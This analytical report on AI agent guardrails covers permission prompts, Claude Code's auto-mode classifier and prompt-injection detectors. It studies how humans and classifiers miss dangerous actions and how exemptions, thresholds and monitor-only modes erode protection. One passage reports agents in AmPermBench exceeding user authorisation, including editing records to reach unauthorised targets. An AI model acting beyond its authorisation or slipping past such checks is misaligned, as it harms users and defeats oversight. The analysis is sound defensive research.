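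Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

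Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Anthropic reports that ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that such a high rate means many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show that, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic also says. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

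Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people don't approve everything, but it is weaker evidence that they check plans more carefully for danger. A developer may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem. Plans may also need changes more often than commands do, so users could reject more of them even if they checked both equally carefully.

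The planted command is much better evidence than either rate because it has a known right answer. Treated as a detector, the human reviewer had a recall of 13.6%. If the 3% rejection rate among ordinary users roughly reflects how often people reject harmless commands, the testers were about 4.5 times as likely to reject a dangerous one, which suggests some of them were reading. After 50 prompts, the ratio falls to less than two. These ratios are approximate because the comparison mixes two groups of people and some of the ordinary users' rejections were surely justified.

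Real developers might do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. Some testers may have noticed the command but approved it because they thought it could do little damage in a test environment, and the study would count that as a miss. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the testers still missed most of the commands.

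Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a low figure. In the post, it announces that an automated classifier will replace most permission prompts by default, and it compares the testers with that classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Using an outside vendor makes a miscount of the approvals less likely, but Anthropic still had an interest in the choice of task and commands. The post doesn't list the commands or give the number of testers who had seen 50 prompts before the planted one.

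The main result would hold even after a large correction for these problems. If real developers caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a routine permission prompt as its last protection against a serious mistake. Attackers can also disguise injected commands as ordinary work, and people would probably catch fewer of these than of the clearly dangerous commands in the study.

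The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who approve quickly may get through more prompts in a session, so the group with 50 or more may contain more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the planted command. Randomizing it would reduce this problem, but wouldn't fully solve it if some testers never reached 50 prompts.

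If the decline is real, the testers might have become used to the look of the prompts, grown tired, or learned that the commands were safe. Learning would be reasonable, since the estimated danger falls with each safe prompt. Someone who began with no idea how often prompts are dangerous could use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next one is dangerous. The rule gives $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ safe prompts, which is one in seven after five prompts and one in 52 after 50.

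Separating these causes would take a different experiment. Researchers could test the effect of repetition by giving one group 50 nearly identical prompts and another 50 varied ones, with the same number of dangerous commands in each set. They could then keep the prompts similar and change how often a dangerous command appears. If catching an early dangerous command made testers much better at spotting a later one, low expectations would be a more likely explanation for the decline than tiredness.

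## How does an ignored guardrail come to be switched off?

When analysts stop reading alerts, the guardrail still drops text and stops tasks, and the people it interrupts still complain. Whoever controls the settings can answer each complaint with a small change. The usual sequence is an exception for one harmless item, broader exceptions, a higher threshold, an indefinite monitor-only mode and, finally, removal. No published study appears to follow an injection guardrail through all five steps. The evidence covers individual steps, and most of it concerns coding agents, firewalls and anti-malware software.

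### Five steps at the example company

Suppose the example company's guardrail drops every output it flags, at an FPR of 1%. One supplier's price list causes 500 false alarms a day, so an engineer exempts that exact text. The ticketing system supplies only 2% of outputs but causes another 4,000 false alarms a day, so the engineer exempts the whole system. But customers write the tickets, and 30 of the day's 100 injections arrive in them. The company then raises the threshold to cut the remaining false alarms by 90%, later stops blocking, and finally removes the detector. All these figures are invented. When the threshold rises, recall falls along the curve in the cost table.

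| Change | Harmless outputs flagged a day | Injections blocked a day | How the company could notice the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 9,999 | 80 | |
| Exempt one exact text | 9,499 | 80 | no loss, because any edit ends the exemption |
| Exempt the ticketing system | 5,499 | 56 | by planting test attacks in tickets |
| Raise the threshold | about 550 | 49 | by planting test attacks of many kinds |
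| Monitor only | about 550, in a log | 0 | by reading the log |
| Remove the detector | 0 | 0 | from the damage, if someone traces it |

Until blocking stops, all the numbers the company watches improve. False alarms fall by 94% and precision rises from 0.8% to about 8%, but 31 more injections get through each day.

Raising a guardrail's threshold can effectively switch it off, even though the settings page still shows it as on. In Liu's tests, PIGuard caught almost none of the AgentDojo attacks when its threshold was strict enough for a 1% FPR. A company that moved from the default threshold to that one would get 95% fewer false alarms and might mistake the change for an improvement.

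The largest single loss in the table occurs when the company switches the detector to monitor-only mode, which is also when users stop complaining. If the company later removes the detector, it loses only a log that perhaps nobody reads by then.

### Broad exceptions in a coding agent

The best direct evidence on exceptions comes from Claude Code. According to UpGuard (2026), a security vendor, when a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to add a rule that lets it run them without asking. The rule has to cover commands that differ slightly, so it may allow the Python interpreter with any arguments. A user who accepts such a rule has allowed almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

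Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules that are practically equivalent. Sixty-two percent had used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

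The 43% could be a share of all active users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost everything, or a share of the rule-writers, which would be about 21% of all users. UpGuard examined 18,470 settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. It found Python rules in 14.5% and rules for Node, another interpreter, in 14.4%, so between 14.5% and 29% of the files had at least one of them. That range fits the lower reading but doesn't rule out the higher one, because UpGuard published in January and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. People who publish a settings file meant for their own machine may also be less careful than most.

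The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once, so the 25% figure for sessions is better evidence of habit. Some of those sessions may have run on disposable machines, where a mistake does little harm. All of these figures describe developers responding to permission prompts, not security teams handling injection alerts. A developer can also change their own settings without anyone's approval. A company with a review process would probably take longer to make a change, but an exception in a shared guardrail affects everyone it covers.

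Exceptions also tend to outlast the reason for them. UpGuard notes that a broad exception for Python stays in the settings file once someone has added it. Only 1.1% of the settings files contained any rule forbidding a command, while 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, for example when it showed a command that runs a script but not the script's contents. The reports can't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely. Automatic approval was on in 28% of them, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, and the two figures describe different groups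 of users.

A permission system that learns from repeated approvals can turn a tired user's approvals into a standing rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they grant permissions. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may have approved out of fatigue.

Asking people to write their rules in advance doesn't obviously help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested plain-language rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting files, with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the written rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or using an automated reviewer.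 Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach at the time.

Anthropic says Gusto, a payroll firm, adopted Claude Code's automated reviewer because fatigue from permission prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypass mode, which has no checks at all. This is a customer story in a post promoting the reviewer, and it gives no numbers for the shift.

### Target's alerts and automatic deletion

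*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, describes a breach that Target's security software detected but didn't stop. Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. Starting on 30 November, its FireEye software raised urgent alerts about the same server each time the attackers installed a version of the malware that would carry data out of the network. The security team didn't respond to the FireEye alerts and hadn't allowed the software to delete the malware automatically.

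The attackers began sending out the stolen data on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert. Target's executives testified that they didn't know about the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December. The attackers took about 40 million card numbers and personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate staff concluded that either automatic deletion or a response to the alerts could have blocked the malware. With deletion off, stopping the malware depended on a person reading an alert with the generic name "malware.binary" and acting on it.

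The evidence that false positives were to blame is weaker. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a blog post that relays the press coverage, cites two experts who told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned off automatic deletion because it was known for wrongly flagging data as malware, which could halt email and web traffic. That is a plausible reason for Target's choice, but Target's actual reason isn't public. The Senate staff say only that employees could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. The staff relied on press reports, including Bloomberg's, so their account doesn't independently confirm Bloomberg's.

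### Firewalls that only watch

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and can log or block those that look like attacks. It is probably the closest older equivalent to an injection guardrail, and companies often leave it in monitor-only mode.

Grady and DeMattia (2021) report the most useful survey in *Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security*. They asked 500 organisations what they had done in the previous 12 months because of false positives from their web security tools, including firewalls.

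| Response to false positives | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Moved tools to log or monitor mode | 53% |
| Turned tools off | 12% |
| Did both | 26% |
| Did neither | 9% |

Of the respondents, 79% had stopped blocking with at least one tool, and 38% had turned at least one off. Their tools raised an average of 53 alerts a day, of which 45% were false. The resulting precision of 55% is about 70 times the example company's and slightly better than the 50% that Axelsson thought an officer could cope with. Even so, it evidently wasn't enough to keep the tools on. A likely reason is the damage that a wrong block can do to a website, since 46% of respondents reported that false positives had taken applications offline for a few days or more, and the same share reported this of successful attacks.

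Fastly, a vendor of web security products, commissioned the survey, so it had an interest in showing that older tools fail. The organisations averaged 11 tools each, so an organisation that silenced one tool and kept the other ten would count among the 79%. The 82% who had turned tools off less than a month after deploying them can't be 82% of all 500 respondents, because only 38% had turned any off in the past year. A more believable result is that 92% of the 232 people who answered a follow-up question would prefer blocking mode if false positives fell dramatically.

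Other surveys also found that monitoring without blocking is common, but offer less evidence about why. Help Net Security's *Organizations dissatisfied with WAFs ineffective protection, time-consuming management, high cost* covers a Ponemon Institute survey of 595 US organisations, which the security vendor Cequence released. Data Center Knowledge reports that 43% of them used their firewall to generate alerts without blocking. Larry Ponemon, the institute's founder, blamed the administrative work, which took about 45 hours a week. Some of that work is writing exceptions to deal with false positives, and he suggested that these exceptions partly defeat the firewall's purpose. A separate Ponemon Institute report for the network equipment maker Juniper did attribute monitor-only firewalls to worries about false positives, and suggested that this concern affected most installed firewalls.

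Some of these firewalls may have been in a trial that later ended. Cloudflare (2026) says that security teams usually start in logging mode to learn which rules can safely block traffic. It also says that once a rule in a traditional firewall blocks a request, the firewall stops evaluating it, so teams have a reason to stay in logging mode if they want to see what the other rules would have done. Survey data can't distinguish a careful trial from a forgotten one unless they include how long each firewall has been in that mode.

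### The missing survey of AI guardrails

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many organisations have switched off an AI guardrail because of false positives. The closest ones measure which controls organisations have in place. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a Check Point survey of 1,042 IT and security professionals in early 2026. Only 17% of organisations had broadly deployed runtime controls such as input validation and output filtering for their AI applications, and 71% reported more false positives from their security tools. The survey doesn't separate organisations that removed a control from those that never had one.

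Many companies may have no blocking guardrail to switch off. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* found that only 23% of organisations enforce AI security at the moment of action, and that 91% learn what an agent did only afterwards. Aikido, a security vendor, reports that two thirds of its respondents had bypassed security, dismissed findings or delayed fixes because of false positives, but it asked about security tools in general.

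The published cases are only anecdotes from a support forum. In *How to fix innocuous prompts being flagged as jailbreaks?*, Suard (2024) describes an application on Microsoft's Azure service that treated a request for a catalogue of flow control valves as a jailbreak. Suard set the jailbreak filter to "off", but the service kept blocking the prompts.

In the second case, a guardrail was blamed for refusals it probably did not cause. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained that a model refused ordinary business requests such as booking medical appointments. Another forum member advised turning off Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for jailbreaks and indirect injections, which he called notorious for flagging legitimate requests. A Microsoft moderator endorsed the advice. Mujtaba then moved the deployment to a different data-centre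 region, and the refusals reportedly stopped. Turning off the detector would have removed its protection and probably not stopped the refusals.

Some products make guardrails easy to switch off. Slack lets administrators set the content filters on its AI features to "None", and says they may want to adjust the filters if legitimate uses, such as searching for security information, are being blocked. The default setting covers prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech and sexual content together, so an administrator who wants to end false alarms about prompt injection has to turn off the other filters too, although Slack's remaining protections stay on.

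### Who gains from switching it off

A false block immediately affects a specific person, such as a manager whose report stopped halfway or someone whose supplier's quotation went missing, and that person knows whom to call. A prevented attack leaves at most a line in a log, which someone has to read to learn that there was an attack. Even then, nobody can be sure that the attack would have worked on the agent. An engineer who loosens the guardrail is thanked that week, while any breach may come a year later and have several causes.

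The people who decide whether to keep a guardrail may also bear only some of the costs. Suppose the example company's guardrail runs at an FPR of 0.1%, catches 70 injections a day, and a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If one unit is the cost of a false alarm, the guardrail saves the company 7,000 units a day and costs it 1,000. But if the product team bears the whole cost of the false alarms and expects to bear only a tenth of the damage from an attack, the guardrail saves the team 700 units a day and costs it 1,000. Removing it would make the team better off by 300 units a day and the company worse off by 6,000. A product manager who wants it removed isn't being careless about security, because anyone who bore all the false-alarm costs and less than a seventh of the damage would have the same incentive.

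Divided ownership is common. In Grady and DeMattia's survey, 18% of respondents said the security team was primarily responsible for securing web applications, compared with 32% for IT operations and 21% for developers. At 73% of the organisations, different teams were responsible for different applications.

Security teams have their own reason to agree to switch a guardrail off. TechTarget's *How to reduce false positive alerts and increase cybersecurity* notes that wrong automatic blocks can damage the credibility of the whole security programme. A security manager might reasonably give up one noisy guardrail to keep the product team's cooperation on something more important.

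Compliance requirements can discourage companies from removing a security tool, even if it doesn't block anything. Grady and DeMattia mention that companies buy web application firewalls partly to satisfy these requirements, and a company that removes its firewall may have to explain why. Leaving it in monitor-only mode stops the complaints and keeps the product on the inventory, which may be why monitor-only mode was so much more common than removal in their survey. Passing an audit doesn't guarantee that a tool is allowed to act. Target passed its card-industry audit in September 2013, two months before the attackers got in.

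### Latency, price and overlap

False positives aren't the only reason to remove a guardrail, and some removals that people blame on them may have other causes.

Latency affects every task, including the ones with no false alarm. If each check takes half a second and the agent waits for it, 20 checks add ten seconds to a task, or about 139 hours of waiting a day across the example company's 50,000 tasks. At five minutes each, false alarms take 833 hours a day at an FPR of 1% but 83 hours at 0.1%. A company that has reduced its false positives could therefore lose more time to latency than to false alarms. Half a second is an assumption, and a small classifier may be much faster than a large model acting as a judge.

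Price has a similar effect, because the company pays for each check whatever the result. Microsoft leaves spotlighting, one of its defences against indirect injection, off by default. Spotlighting encodes documents to mark them as less trustworthy, which carries no direct charge but adds tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. When Anthropic announced that the automated reviewer would become the default, it stopped charging many customers for the reviewer's tokens, which suggests it saw even a small charge as an obstacle.

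Overlap is the best of the three reasons to switch off a guardrail, which adds little if something else already stops the same attacks. TechTarget advises security teams to turn off checks that produce many false positives, or to log them without alerting, if another tool detects the same activity more accurately.

The overlap can depend on the model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on several coding agents for Anthropic. With the automated reviewer on, no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models. In bypass mode, without extra safeguards, their average success rate was 0.09%, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts. On that evidence, a company using those models would lose almost no protection against injection by removing the reviewer. But GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, followed 19.03% of the attacks without an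 automated reviewer and 5.83% with OpenAI's, a difference of about 95 attacks in 720.

The Claude result may overstate how well the newer models resist attacks, because the testers had optimised their attacks against an older one. The automated reviewer also blocks destructive mistakes that involve no attacker, so a company that removed it because of its injection results could lose that protection.

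### When removal pays

A guardrail is worth keeping if the attacks it catches would cost more than its false alarms. Dividing one by the other gives the condition

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} > \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi r}$$

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms for each attack caught. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the company should tolerate up to 100 false alarms per attack caught.

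| Setting | Attacks caught a day | False alarms a day | False alarms per attack caught | Daily gain over no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% FPR, 80% recall | 80 | 9,999 | 125 | −2,000 |
| 0.1% FPR, if recall held at 80% | 80 | 1,000 | 12.5 | 7,000 |
| 0.1% FPR, recall falls to 70% | 70 | 1,000 | 14 | 6,000 |
| 1% FPR, 2.1% recall | 2 | 9,999 | about 4,800 | −9,800 |

The current setting loses about 2,000 units a day, so switching the guardrail off is an improvement. But an engineer who compares removal only with the current setting misses a better option. Moving the threshold to 0.1% would gain 8,000 units a day over the current setting and 6,000 over removal, even with the lower recall. The last row uses PIGuard's recall on AgentDojo. A company that got the same result on its own traffic would be right to remove that detector, unless another threshold did far better.

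The condition also applies to exceptions. In the five-step example, the ticketing system produced 4,000 false alarms for 24 attacks caught, or 167 per attack, so exempting it saves the company 1,600 units a day at a cost ratio of 100. That holds only while attackers don't know about the exemption, because once they do, they have a strong reason to send their injections as tickets.

The guardrail is harder to justify if the agent would have ignored some of the attacks anyway, and once the price of the checks and the time users spend waiting are counted. Suppose the ratio of 100 applies to an injection that works, and the agent would have ignored three in five, roughly the proportion Biswas found for the document injections he tried. At an FPR of 0.1%, the 70 attacks caught are then worth 2,800 units instead of 7,000. The guardrail still gains 1,800 units a day before subtracting the price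 of the checks and the waiting time. If the agent would have ignored more than about six in seven of the injections, the company would be better off removing the guardrail even before subtracting those.

The biggest uncertainty is the base rate of injections. At a 1% FPR and 80% recall, the detector raises about 1,560 false alarms per attack caught if there are 8 injections per million outputs, but only 12.5 if there are 1,000. At a cost ratio of 100, removing the detector is clearly right in the first case and clearly wrong in the second. A company in monitor-only mode can estimate the rate by reading a sample of what the detector flags. After removal it has no flagged outputs to sample, so the rate could rise enough to justify the detector without the company finding out.

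## What lowers the cost of false positives without giving up recall?

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. A company that wants to keep its recall has to save somewhere else, and the daily cost of false alarms has three factors it can work on:

$$\text{cost} = \text{harmless items screened} \times \text{FPR} \times \text{cost of one false flag}$$

At the example company's current setting, false positives take 999,900 outputs × 1% × five minutes, or 833 hours a day. Halving any of the three factors halves the total, but they affect recall differently. Screening fewer items misses every attack among those skipped. A detector with better evidence can flag a smaller share of harmless items without losing recall, though in practice some recall is often lost. Reducing the time each false flag takes doesn't by itself miss any attacks, and it can justify a lower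 threshold that catches more.

On the invented detector curve, if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, an FPR of 0.1% minimizes the total cost, at 4,000 units a day with 70% recall. If the company cut the cost of each false alarm to a tenth, the best FPR would be 1%. Recall would rise to 80%, and the total cost would fall to about 3,000 units a day.

### Which actions auto mode checks

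Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer that replaces most permission prompts, works on all three factors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the check, because the developer can review and undo them with version control. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

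Users can add rules that let certain actions skip the check, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. Many users had accepted such rules to get rid of prompts. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file can't switch on auto mode, so a downloaded project can't choose how its commands are reviewed.

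The classifier works in two stages. A language model first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is yes, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

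| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply. The second stage upholds about 4.7% of the first stage's false flags and 89% of its correct ones:

$$8.5\% \times 4.7\% \approx 0.4\%, \qquad 93.4\% \times 89\% \approx 83\%$$

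This arrangement, called a cascade, can't catch more than its first stage catches, and here it loses about ten percentage points of recall. The size of the loss is uncertain because the 17% figure represents only nine of 52 actions, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. The much larger set of synthetic leaks shows the same pattern.

The second stage still makes each block much more reliable. A block by the first stage alone multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 11, compared with about 208 for a block by both stages. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would be worth having unless a miss did more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block.

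In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, but didn't mention overwriting the project's history.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out the agent's explanations prevents the agent from arguing for a dangerous action, and leaving out tool outputs keeps injected text away from the classifier. But without tool outputs, the classifier can't check where a target came from, such as whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked that name up or made it up.

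### Retries and warnings in place of stopped work

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says the agent usually finds one, so a false positive usually leads to a single retry. If every false positive ended the session, a session with 50 harmless checked actions would have an 18% chance of ending by mistake, assuming false positives are independent.

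Quick retries also weaken the case for the second stage, but auto mode's limits on denials strengthen it. If a retry takes ten seconds, 780 retries take a little over two hours, and deleting a production database would do far more harm than that delay. On that basis alone, a company might prefer the fast stage's higher recall. However, auto mode hands over to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. A session would reach 20 false denials after about 235 harmless actions on average with the fast stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

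The hand-over limits how often an agent can keep trying something dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 83% chance of being blocked, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts got through. The real figure could be higher or lower, since the classifier may miss a reworded version of the same action or block every version. When no user is present to ask, auto mode ends the process.

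Suspected injections get even milder treatment. A separate detector scans tool outputs before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, the agent still receives the whole output, but with a warning to distrust the text and return to the user's request. At an FPR of 1%, the example company would attach 9,999 needless warnings a day, but no supplier's quotation would go missing.

A warning protects the company only if the agent heeds it. Auto mode can tolerate that risk because an injected instruction must also produce an action that the classifier allows, and the classifier never receives the injected text. Without a second check, a company that replaced its blocks with warnings would save its users trouble but lose some protection. Anthropic doesn't publish error rates for the injection detector or report how often needless warnings make the agent refuse useful text or do worse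 work.

### Anthropic's tests and an independent one

In the August 2026 tester experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. In Anthropic's command-by-command comparison with the human testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Adding these testers as a second check would therefore have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

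The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. It counted harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Such harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

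Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The shares also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a testing company, to insert attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo reported its successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The added information probably explains much of the gain, but Anthropic doesn't report how the false-positive rate changed,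 so some of the gain could have come from blocking more.

Independent researchers got far worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent has to delete old code branches, cancel stale jobs, restart unhealthy services or remove stored files. The targets the user has authorised sit next to similar ones that belong to someone else or are still in use. Some requests name a single target, while others only hint that some stale jobs need attention.

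The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%).

The exemption for file edits was part of the problem. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it sometimes edited the project's records, for instance by deleting an entry from a list of stored files. The classifier didn't check these edits, which made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unauthorised. On the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

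| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | none given |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after changes | 7% | none given |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, checked actions only | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

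Across AmPermBench, auto mode blocked 19% of unauthorised actions and 20% of authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random. The rates varied widely by task. For job cancellations, it blocked 47% of unauthorised actions and 11% of authorised ones. For service restarts, it blocked one of four unauthorised actions and 13 of 40 authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues call their benchmark, AmPermBench, a stress test and say its results don't contradict Anthropic's. The results differ partly because the two evaluations used different kinds of harmless action. Most of the 10,000 calls by Anthropic's employees were probably routine, whereas every authorised action in AmPermBench closely resembles an unauthorised one. Shire and Kim's injection detector showed the same kind of gap between ordinary prompts and harmless prompts about security.

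The dangerous actions differ too. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues counted every action on an unauthorised target, whether or not a user would have noticed. The 17% may therefore be too low even for Anthropic's traffic. The 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary use either, because more than half of the actions in the test were unauthorised.

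Overall, the agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without any checks and 32.8% with auto mode. That is four more tasks out of 128, with one run each, so the difference could be chance. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, and nobody appears to have repeated the test. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Running a command before judging it

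Some false positives occur because the reviewer lacks the information it needs. A developer might ask an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile determines whether that command deletes temporary files or the source code. A reviewer that sees only the command has to treat both cases alike.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the workspace with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to make. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and sends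 the agent the reason.

The test uses 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, so only the tool's hidden code differs.

| What the reviewing model receives | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
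| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects made the reviewer safer but did not reduce its false alarms. Observing the effects cut false blocks from 63 of 102 to one, and harm fell by more than half. This is the clearest example here of reducing false positives without losing detection. With only 102 cases, the true rate of false blocks could still be about 5%.

The result also depends on the model that reads the report. With a weaker model, observed effects lowered false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, evidently because the model judged some dangerous reports to be safe.

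Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on the same tasks. It blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper instead, those figures fell to 2.0% and 6.9%. They had replaced both the agent and auto mode's classifier with other companies' models, so these figures don't describe the product customers use. The comparison between the two designs is still fair because both used the same models. On a second benchmark, where about 40% of the tasks contained injected instructions, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% with Caper.

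Running a command before deciding whether to allow it works only if its effects can be undone. Restoring a folder brings back deleted files, but it can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again, so Caper blocks network access until it reaches a decision. An attacker could also write a tool that does nothing harmful when it detects the trial run, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes such an attacker.

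The trial run added about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. For the example company's email and purchasing agents, the same idea would mean drafting a message or order and checking the draft before sending it.

### When escalation reaches almost everything

In a cascade, the company escalates only uncertain cases to an expensive reviewer. How well this works depends on both the first detector and the reviewer, and both went wrong in eBay's October 2026 study.

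Lan and colleagues tested three first-stage detectors, or gates: the larger and smaller versions of Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a commercial model built to give probabilities that software can act on. Each gate could allow an input, block it or pass it to a reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for a final decision. They fitted the gates on 2,000 examples and the reviewer on another 1,000, all separate from the test data.

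None of the models was good enough to block attacks on its own at a low false-positive rate. At a 1% rate, Jev caught 12.5% of attacks, GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%, and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught 1.2% and 0.9%, about the same as random flagging would.

They then found that for the whole system to miss less than 1% of attacks, the gate would have to escalate 91.9% of inputs with the larger Prompt Guard 2, 92.5% with the smaller one and 92.6% with Jev. At those rates, the system blocked between 40.6% and 45.8% of harmless inputs. The gate saved little work, since the reviewer still had to judge about nine inputs in ten. The reviewer took 3.9 seconds on average for each, compared with 44 milliseconds for the larger Prompt Guard 2.

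The reviewer's cut-off explains most of the false blocks. The reviewer, GPT-5.5, gave each input a probability of being an attack, and the researchers set the cut-off at 0.0527 to miss as few attacks as possible. On the calibration examples, this caught every attack but also flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs, so escalating a harmless input was almost the same as blocking it. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same model flagged only 13% of harmless inputs in the main test, but it missed 17% of attacks, so escalating to it couldn't have brought misses below 1%.

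The test mix explains most of the escalation, because attacks made up 88.2% of the 47,611 inputs. If the gate's confidence is rarely high enough to block an attack, it has to send almost all attacks to the reviewer, and 99% of them would be 87% of all inputs. About 86% of the attacks also came from BIPIA, the benchmark on which most of Liu's detectors did badly.

The example company would therefore escalate a much smaller share, because nearly all of its inputs are harmless. If the reviewer behaved in the test as it had in calibration, the larger Prompt Guard 2 escalated about 41% of the harmless inputs. At a million outputs a day, the company would review roughly 410,000 and block about 405,000 harmless ones to catch 99 injections. That is less than half the workload implied by the headline figure, but the guardrail would still be useless.

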